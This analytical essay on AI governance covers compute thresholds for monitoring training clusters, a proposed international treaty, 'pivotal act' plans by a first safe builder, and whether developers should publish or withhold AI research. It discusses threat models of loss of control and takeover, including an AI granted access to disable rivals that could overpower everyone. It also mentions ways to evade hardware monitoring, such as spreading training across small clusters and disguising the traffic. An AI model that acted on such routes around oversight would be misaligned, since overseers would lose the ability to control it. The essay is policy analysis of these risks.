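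Small clusters are hard to find. The table shows roughly how many H100 chips a group would need to finish a training run in four months. It uses the price and efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume for a 16-chip cluster. The last column gives their judgement of how easily authorities could find a cluster of each size.

| Training run | Chips needed | Price of the chips | Can authorities find them? |
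|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | $3 billion | Easily |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | $300 million | Probably |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | $30 million | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | $3 million | Only with difficulty |
| 10²³ FLOP | 10 | $300,000 | Too small for their proposal to cover |

Hardware control therefore becomes doubtful when a dangerous system can be trained on about $30 million worth of chips, and it probably fails at a few hundred thousand dollars. Grok 4's training run was large enough, by a wide margin, that authorities could find it. But at the published rates of improvement, hardware control would become doubtful for an equally capable system one to four years after Grok 4's release.

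A group can also split a large training run among many small clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents. Those models are small by current standards, but the survey suggests large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It also cites a broader objection from Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require total control of the world's networks. His objection is persuasive for small systems but less so for the largest ones, because relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026).

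To stop people from combining small clusters, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that training across clusters produces, though a competent group might disguise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that it may be hard to exempt even data centres with only hundreds of chips. Each reduction in the size limit for exemption brings more harmless owners under inspection.

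Controls on training also have to stop the first dangerous system, because controlling copies is much harder. Barnett points out that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If its developer promises to delete it, other countries cannot reliably check that every copy is gone.

### The time that efficiency leaves

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why controlling hardware can be useful even though cheaper training eventually makes it ineffective. More efficient methods have an access effect, which lets people with small budgets do what only the leaders could do before, and a performance effect, which lets the leaders do more with the same budget. The largest investors therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, and others acquire it later.

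If governments watch the largest clusters, they can learn about the ability during this interval and prepare. In biology, for example, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA before a model that helps design pathogens becomes cheap to train. Pilz and colleagues advised developers not to shorten the interval by publishing weights. Hardware control thus makes withholding a method or a model more useful, because both measures give people time to prepare before small groups can build the system.

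Some new capabilities first appear in systems that take relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would be a far more serious case. If it can reach human level on one graphics card, the first builder may never use a monitored cluster, and inspectors may have no time to prepare.

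Pilz and colleagues also recognised that time helps less if nobody can control the system. A leading company might correctly judge that its model is uncontrollable and refuse to run it, but training would keep getting cheaper until a less careful group built a similar model. They thought governments might then need to impose moratoria on some kinds of research, and that even global coordination with strict oversight of computing might not fully contain the spread of such models.

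### Limits on research

Proposals for a worldwide limit on training date back at least to the draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and colleagues, published a more detailed proposal in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which might take decades.

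The agreement would limit computation as follows:

- It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- It would ban further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP, since many of their weights are already public and nobody can recall them.
- It would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²² FLOP, and these could use only methods on an approved list.
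- It would require owners to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

Sixteen such chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit is meant to make an illegal run at a hidden site impractically slow. But if the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the limit has to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues concluded that home computers would eventually become dangerous, but they weren't sure that anyone could monitor them and thought it would be wrong to try.

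The proposed agreement would therefore also restrict research on more efficient ways to train general AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and better AI chips. It would allow research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. These restrictions are meant to make it harder for many groups to find a method for building powerful AI. By keeping computing costs high, they also help ensure that few groups can carry it out. They have to start before someone finds the decisive method, since people can't forget it afterwards.

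To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That estimate is plausible for today's language models but less convincing for an undiscovered algorithm, whose inventor might work alone on toy models that need far less than 10²² FLOP. The proposal could extend the restrictions to brain-inspired AI, but officials would have to guess which ideas were dangerous before anyone had shown that they worked. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be much less effective once AI can do the research.

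The restrictions would also forbid people to publish or teach prohibited work, so they include a disclosure policy that states enforce on everyone. A single developer who stays silent can't stop others from publishing, but this policy would apply to them too. It also raises questions about free speech. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped its case over Howard Morland's article before the Supreme Court could decide.

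Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the power to track researchers and inspect computers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would put perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon, but weaker if the agreement has to last for decades while inspections expand to ever smaller machines because training needs less computing power. The proposed governing council would also start with only two countries, each with a veto, and other states may not trust either.

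A partial agreement would delay AI development relatively little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A state that left the agreement could also start training quickly, because the plan lets existing chips keep running approved models.

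Scher and colleagues thought neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such an agreement. In August 2026 Barnett still thought world leaders were unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections. He recommended less demanding steps that would keep an agreement possible, such as locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in few places and requiring companies to report what their AI can do. Governments could take these steps without deciding to stop AI development. He wanted them to act early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how little computation a dangerous system will need.

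Both kinds of control have to be working before a hard takeoff begins. The 2025 proposal gives countries 120 days to list their chip clusters and move them into monitored facilities. A three-week takeoff that started on the day of signing would end about three months before that deadline.

### Defence by the first safe builder

If nobody can stop the other builders beforehand, a careful project might build a safe system first and use it to protect the world. AI safety researchers often call such a decisive step a pivotal act. The premise that nobody can correct a mistake once takeoff has begun may be false, because a powerful AI might be fast enough to do so. This is the only one of these measures whose main tool could be built during a takeoff, although the safety work has to be done first.

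The project's lead must be long enough for the remaining safety work, the takeoff and the time needed to set up the protection. If P is this last period, the earlier condition becomes

D ≥ S + T + P.

Suppose the safety work is finished, takeoff lasts three weeks, and putting the protection in place takes another four. In the model with 1,000 other groups and the same invented rates, the chance that none of them builds an unsafe system in those seven weeks is 26 per cent under openness and 87 per cent under secrecy. With 10,000 groups, it is almost zero under openness and 26 per cent under secrecy. A quick defence can therefore make secrecy valuable again even when many people could build the system. The model is a little too pessimistic, because the first AI might stop a rival that starts in the sixth week before that rival's own takeoff is complete.

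The powers this requires depend on whether defence is easier than attack. In the mildest version, the project sells or gives away protection, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws. Pilz and colleagues thought this could work against weaker systems because the leaders would have better models and more chips. Even so, defending networks might require permission to act inside them without waiting for a human, and protecting people from manipulation might mean reading their private messages. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough, since some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be far easier to carry out than to prevent. In that case, the first safe AI couldn't protect people from the unsafe systems that follow, which is the problem Bergal described.

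In the stronger version, the project prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. It would have to discover every attempt and disable the computers or persuade their owners to stop. If a graphics card were enough to build one, this would take something close to Bostrom's panopticon, run by whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom observed that a single dominant superpower could in theory stabilise the world this way, and that his argument on its own didn't require the superpower's methods to be fully legitimate. He said this to clarify how little the hypothesis requires, and did not recommend it.

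Critics regard such a plan as a takeover of the world by well-meaning people. A private company has no authority to break into computers in other countries, and a government that did so might provoke a war. Even if the AI obeyed, the plan would give a few people the concentrated power that Kokotajlo warned about, and nobody could take it back.

The plan could also be more dangerous than the threat if the project mistakenly trusts its own AI. An AI that can shut down every rival has the access it would need to overpower everyone, and the project would have given it that access deliberately. The pressure to act before the next group finishes would leave little time for another test.

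A project could reduce the problem of legitimacy by agreeing with governments beforehand on what its AI may do, who can give it orders and who can switch it off. It would have to tell them roughly what it expects to build, and when. It could still keep secret how to build it, but the negotiations might last years, and the governments would know there was something worth stealing.

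## Which combinations make disclosure policy matter

A treaty that requires inspection of every large chip cluster makes a dangerous recipe harder to carry out, which changes what a developer gains by keeping the recipe secret. Because the four conditions affect one another in this way, evidence about only one of them, such as a fall in the cost of training, isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

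The table covers the main combinations of three conditions. It assumes that a careful developer has the recipe and that the fourth condition, control, is difficult but that this developer could manage it with more time. Openness here includes releasing the weights.

| Recipe and takeoff | What secrecy changes | What openness changes | Main stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find, easy to carry out, hard takeoff | Delays the first unsafe system by weeks or months | Brings that system forward | Timing |
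| Hard to find, easy to carry out, hard takeoff | Can hold off other builders for years | Lets thousands of groups build at once | Survival |
| Hard to find, costly to carry out, hard takeoff | Preserves a lead over a few large rivals | Ends the lead and lets small groups run the system | Survival and power |
| Easy to find, costly to carry out, hard takeoff | Protects a short lead and keeps small groups out | Lets small groups run the system | Survival for the weights, timing for the method |
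| Costly to carry out, slow takeoff | Helps the leader keep its profits and influence | Strengthens other owners of large data centres | Power |
| Easy to carry out, slow takeoff | Gives people time to prepare, if the recipe is hard to find | Spreads useful and harmful abilities widely | Power, and survival if attack is much easier than defence |

### When takeoff is hard

Suppose 10,000 groups have studied the same textbook and own the hardware to apply it. One of them works out how to build a dangerous system and keeps the method secret. As in the first-builder model, another group will probably work it out within weeks, so publishing might only bring the disaster forward by a few weeks.

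Disclosure matters more when a retired mathematician finds an algorithm that nobody else was looking for, even if it runs on a home computer. If she posts it, hobbyists will be running it within days. If she tells only a few people who might be able to make it safe, they may have years to work on it. Her choice could decide whether anyone survives, provided she is right that nobody else is close to finding it.

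A company with an equally obscure method that needs 100,000 chips has fewer builders to worry about, because perhaps only five other organisations own that many. If the company says nothing, it might have a year to finish its safety work. If it publishes the method, the least careful of the five can start a takeoff as soon as its training run ends. If it also releases the weights, thousands of people with only a few chips each could start one. Whoever controls the system after a successful takeoff could also dominate everyone else.

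If all five of the company's rivals are following the same line of research and will reach the method within a month, keeping it secret mainly affects who is first. The weights still need protecting, because most people outside those six organisations lack the chips to train the system themselves. As long as nobody releases or steals the weights, only six organisations have to agree to wait.

### When takeoff is slow

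Survival depends less on what an AI company publishes if its AI takes ten years to progress from clerical work to running whole industries, and each version needs a bigger data centre than the last. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander compared the fear of such a company with the old fear that Microsoft's Windows monopoly would give it control of the internet. Apple and Google outcompeted Microsoft instead. He also expected the government to break up any AI company that grew too powerful. Ten years would give a government time to do that and to respond to some control failures.

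Publication still affects who ends up with power. Bostrom pointed out that if everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and money can buy computing power. Governments and rich companies would then have the most influence after advanced AI arrives, as they did before. If algorithms stay secret, one laboratory with a lucky breakthrough could overtake them all. Whether openness is better in this case depends partly on whether one trusts today's powerful institutions more than the lucky laboratory. Publishing the science and code also makes it harder for a government to take over AI development, because more of the work then happens elsewhere, including abroad.

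If small firms can afford to build each version, openness comes closest to what Altman and Musk hoped for. For example, if an openly shared program for finding software flaws improves steadily over ten years, thousands of firms use it to repair their products while criminals use it to attack them, and both sides have time to adapt. If the inventor keeps the program secret and nobody else is close to building it, the worst flaws can be repaired before criminals have it, but everyone depends on the inventor for protection. If others can easily work out how to build it, secrecy only delays the contest between firms and criminals.

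A slow takeoff is more dangerous if the new ability makes attack far easier than defence. A few years of secrecy could then save many lives, if governments used the time to prepare.

### How the difficulty of control changes the answer

Suppose a careful developer would be 12 months ahead of its nearest careless rival under secrecy and two months ahead under openness. Before running its system, it needs S months of safety work. To keep the example simple, takeoff takes no time and the first safe system protects everyone. If S is two or less, the developer finishes in time under either policy. If S is more than 12, it fails under either. The effect of secrecy on the chance of keeping control is therefore

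P(2 < S ≤ 12).

Nobody knows S, but a developer might hold beliefs like these:

| Safety work needed | Probability | Result under secrecy | Result under openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so even careless builders succeed | 30% | Control | Control |
| Up to 2 months | 10% | Control | Control |
| More than 2 and up to 12 months | 15% | Control | Loss of control |
| More than 12 months | 45% | Loss of control | Loss of control |

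The chance of keeping control is 55 per cent under secrecy and 40 per cent under openness, and the whole difference comes from the 15 per cent in the third row. An optimist who is sure control is easy and a pessimist who is sure it would take decades can agree that disclosure has no effect on survival, although they disagree about almost everything else, including whether anyone should build the system.

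If nobody could solve the control problem in the time available, disclosure policy affects only when the disaster happens. This conclusion is less certain than it seems, because the policy partly determines how much time is available. In the example, keeping the secret for three years would avert the disaster in some of the cases in the last row.

If AI is easy to control, disclosure policy can still matter a great deal because it may determine who holds power, even though nobody's survival depends on it. The argument that openness is better because it spreads power is doubtful in a hard takeoff. If the first obedient AI can disable all its rivals within three weeks, publishing the method lets many more people compete to be first, but one of them still ends up with all the power. Openness spreads power more reliably when takeoff is slow enough for several systems to develop at the same time.

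People also disagree about how bad concentrated power would be. Alexander said he would prefer limited constitutional government to rule by Google, but that a Google-run world with a helpful superintelligence and no scarcity would be nowhere near as bad as extinction. He added that the United States had mostly failed to exploit its brief nuclear monopoly. Kokotajlo, by contrast, came to see concentrated power as a main reason for openness about capabilities. The nuclear comparison has limits, because the American monopoly lasted only four years and the bomb couldn't govern a country for whoever held it.

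Bostrom distinguished two outcomes that openness makes less likely. In one, a small group captures the future. The other is a "singleton", a world in which one decision-making body, anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship, can settle the most important disputes. Someone might want to prevent the first and still welcome the second, since a world without such a body may be unable to restrain dangerous technologies. If the goal is to reduce existential risk, he thought closer competition would probably worsen the political problem overall. He found it more plausible that close competition is desirable if only people alive today count, because the wealth created by advanced AI could be so vast that getting some share would matter far more to each of them than getting a large one.

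### Choosing without knowing the case

A developer must choose a disclosure policy before it knows which combination is real, but it can weight each combination by its probability. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that, if control is easy, power would be equally well distributed under both policies.

| Case | Probability | Good outcome under secrecy | Good outcome under openness | Effect of secrecy on the total |
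|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find and carry out, hard takeoff | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Control so easy that careless builders succeed | 30% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Costly to carry out, slow takeoff | 15% | 80% | 84% | −0.6 points |
| Hard to find, easy to carry out, hard takeoff | 5% | 60% | 10% | +2.5 points |

The overall chance of a good outcome is 46 per cent under secrecy and 44.1 per cent under openness. Secrecy is ahead by 1.9 points, even though the developer is 80 per cent sure that the policy makes no difference. If the case with a 50 per cent probability had a 40 per cent chance of ending well under both policies, instead of 5 per cent, both totals would rise by 17.5 points and the gap would not change. Cases where the policy makes no difference do not affect which policy is better, however likely they are and however they end.

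The case that favours secrecy has a probability of only 5 per cent. If the developer lowered that to 1 per cent and moved the other 4 points to the first case, openness would be ahead by 0.1. Nobody can estimate the probability of an undiscovered, easily followed recipe to within a few points, so an example like this can't prove that secrecy is right. It does show that a developer should try to estimate the probabilities of the last two cases. Refining the 50 per cent figure would be a waste of time unless it changed them.

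The example so far has left out the drawbacks of secrecy. Bostrom listed several that apply whether or not a developer's secret turns out to be decisive. Many AI researchers want to publish, partly to show future employers what they can do, so a secretive laboratory finds it harder to hire them. Its managers have fewer ways to compare their work with outside standards. Laboratories that don't talk to one another repeat each other's experiments. People who could have used a published method must pay for it or do without. Bostrom mentioned the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year, a number that self-driving vehicles might eventually reduce to a low level. Even a small delay to such a technology would mean many more deaths.

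The size of these drawbacks is uncertain. Companies may invest less in research if they can't profit from the results, so requiring every developer to publish could slow progress. Bostrom thought that a single developer choosing to be open would more plausibly speed progress up, especially if its research was theoretical. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety work, so an apparent drawback of secrecy may be partly a benefit.

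Suppose the developer decides that the general drawbacks of secrecy are, on balance, as bad as a 3-percentage-point drop in the chance of a good outcome. It expects these drawbacks in every case, so secrecy goes from 1.9 points ahead to 1.1 behind. Someone who had already excluded the two policy-irrelevant cases would count the drawbacks only in the remaining 20 per cent, or 0.6 points. They would still put secrecy 1.3 points ahead and choose the wrong policy. The developer can safely ignore a case only if the policies are equally good there in every way that counts, including their general drawbacks.

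The effects of a delay caused by secrecy may also differ from case to case. When control is easy, the delay postpones medicines without improving safety. But anyone who values extra time would count the delay in favour of secrecy when disaster is almost certain.

Developers can set different policies for different results. If most of secrecy's general harm comes from hiding safety research and ordinary engineering, a developer can publish those and withhold only the few results that might complete a dangerous recipe. In the example, this selective secrecy would be better than openness if its harm fell below 1.9 points and it kept the full benefit of secrecy in the last case.

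### Playing to your outs

In AI safety, concentrating on the cases where one's choice counts is called "playing to your outs". In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was very likely doomed and should aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant doing whatever most improved the odds of survival. Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepted the strategy for the sake of argument but found the slogan demotivating, so he suggested one from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player's "outs" are the cards that could still win a game the player is losing badly. The player stops trying to limit the damage and plans as though one of those cards will come, while knowing that it probably won't.

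If the recipe is obscure, as in the last row of the example, a developer's choice about what to publish could still improve the outcome. It therefore makes sense for the developer to act as if the recipe were obscure, as long as doing so does little harm in the likelier cases.

Several readers of the post doubted that the idea works outside a card game. A *Magic* player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. One commenter warned that people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. A laboratory might cut itself off from outside researchers because it assumes its recipe is obscure, then learn that the recipe was common and that those researchers had been the best hope. Another possible out is that the situation is less desperate than it looks, and the commenter who raised it thought that ordinary good play would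 then usually beat a gamble.

Another commenter imagined a hundred people who each pursue their own outs and get in one another's way. This is especially likely with disclosure, because one laboratory that publishes a method to attract help can undo the secrecy of all the others.

Ladish knew that the slogan might encourage what Yudkowsky calls "comfortable improbabilities", pleasant assumptions that are unlikely to be true. But he thought it legitimate to work on one thing that any successful plan requires, even if the other requirements might not be met. Each extra assumption makes a plan less likely to matter. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 30 per cent chance of being true, it has less than a 3 per cent chance of applying. One reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea.

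People also go from planning around an assumption to believing it. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024) describes the usual first step, in which someone says that if an assumption is false we are doomed anyway, so we might as well assume it is true. The worse step is to invent reasons why the assumption was never doubtful. An observer heard people do this aloud while planning solutions to difficult puzzles. They said the puzzle was impossible unless a certain assumption held, admitted they wouldn't normally think it likely, and then gave it a probability of about 70 per cent.

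A subtler mistake is to take for granted an outcome that the decision affects. *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* argues that superintelligence must be steerable "or nothing else matters", so we can assume that powerful AI will help solve hard problems in every future that matters. This is reasonable when people are deciding what to do with a controllable AI, but not when they are deciding whether to publish a recipe, because publication may leave too little time to make the AI controllable. In the example with a 12-month lead, openness changes the outcome from control to loss of control in 15 per cent of cases, and anyone who considers only the futures in which control succeeds would leave those cases out.

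How success is measured also matters. Yudkowsky wanted people to maximise the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Raising the chance of survival from 1 per cent to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 33 per cent to 50. The two improvements are about equal on his scale, even though the first adds one percentage point and the second adds 17. A developer who is unsure how bad things are should therefore give extra weight to the possibility that humanity's chances are middling, since the same effort may raise the chance of survival far more in that case. The logarithm is more useful for keeping up morale when the chances are tiny.

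### Publishing now or later

Bostrom's suggestion that early openness does little harm depends on how long information takes to spread. Suppose a new training method would become common knowledge within three years even if its inventors kept it secret. If dangerous AI is ten years away, every serious builder will have the method by then, whether or not the inventors publish it. If dangerous AI is 18 months away, publishing gives careless rivals a method they might otherwise not have by then.

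This reasoning leaves out how results build on each other. A method published today may lead to another next year, and ten years could become eight. Bostrom expected the effect to be modest, because a little more openness shouldn't change the overall speed of AI development much. That is plausible for most papers, but less so for a result that supplies the missing piece of an easily built system.

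In a note to the same discussion, he suggested that if moving from closed to open is easier than moving from open to closed, a developer that publishes early gives up a valuable option, which favours starting closed. Reddel (2020), in *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, gave three reasons to think that moving from closed to open is easier. Scientists and programmers generally prefer openness, and they tend to praise a laboratory that publishes more and criticise one that publishes less, as they criticised OpenAI over GPT-2. Published information is also almost impossible to withdraw.

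Reddel compared the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn, where each draw changes the mix for the next. If the rules favour one colour, the urn gradually fills with it. In the same way, a research culture biased towards openness would drift until everything was public, and there might not be enough time to reverse the drift shortly before advanced AI arrived. He was cautious about the model, partly because the drift is certain to reach full openness only if it continues forever, and because the bias might be tiny or absent.

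OpenAI's later history is evidence against the first two reasons. The company withheld the details of major systems despite criticism and still attracted staff and investors, so a developer can evidently close its future research fairly easily when doing so is profitable. The third reason still holds, because a developer can't take back what it has already released, and it matters most for a dangerous recipe.

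The value of waiting depends on what a developer expects to learn. Suppose a result has a 2 per cent chance of being the missing piece of a dangerous system, and that publishing it would then cut the chance of a good outcome by 50 percentage points. Publishing now would lower the chance of a good outcome by an expected 1 point. If a year of private testing would show whether the result is dangerous, and losing outside help would lower that chance by only 0.3 points, the developer should wait. If the developer would learn nothing from the year, waiting only postpones the same decision.

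If a developer starts closed, rivals have little reason to believe its promise to share later, so they have less reason to put safety ahead of winning. A company that has grown rich from its secrets may also find reasons to keep them forever. A developer could solve part of this problem by making a binding promise to share the profits or the use of its AI while keeping secret how it was built.

A developer that plans to switch between openness and secrecy, in either direction, has to do so before a hard takeoff starts. A laboratory that publishes freely today and intends to close later should therefore decide in advance which test result or discovery will make it stop publishing, and who has the authority to order that.
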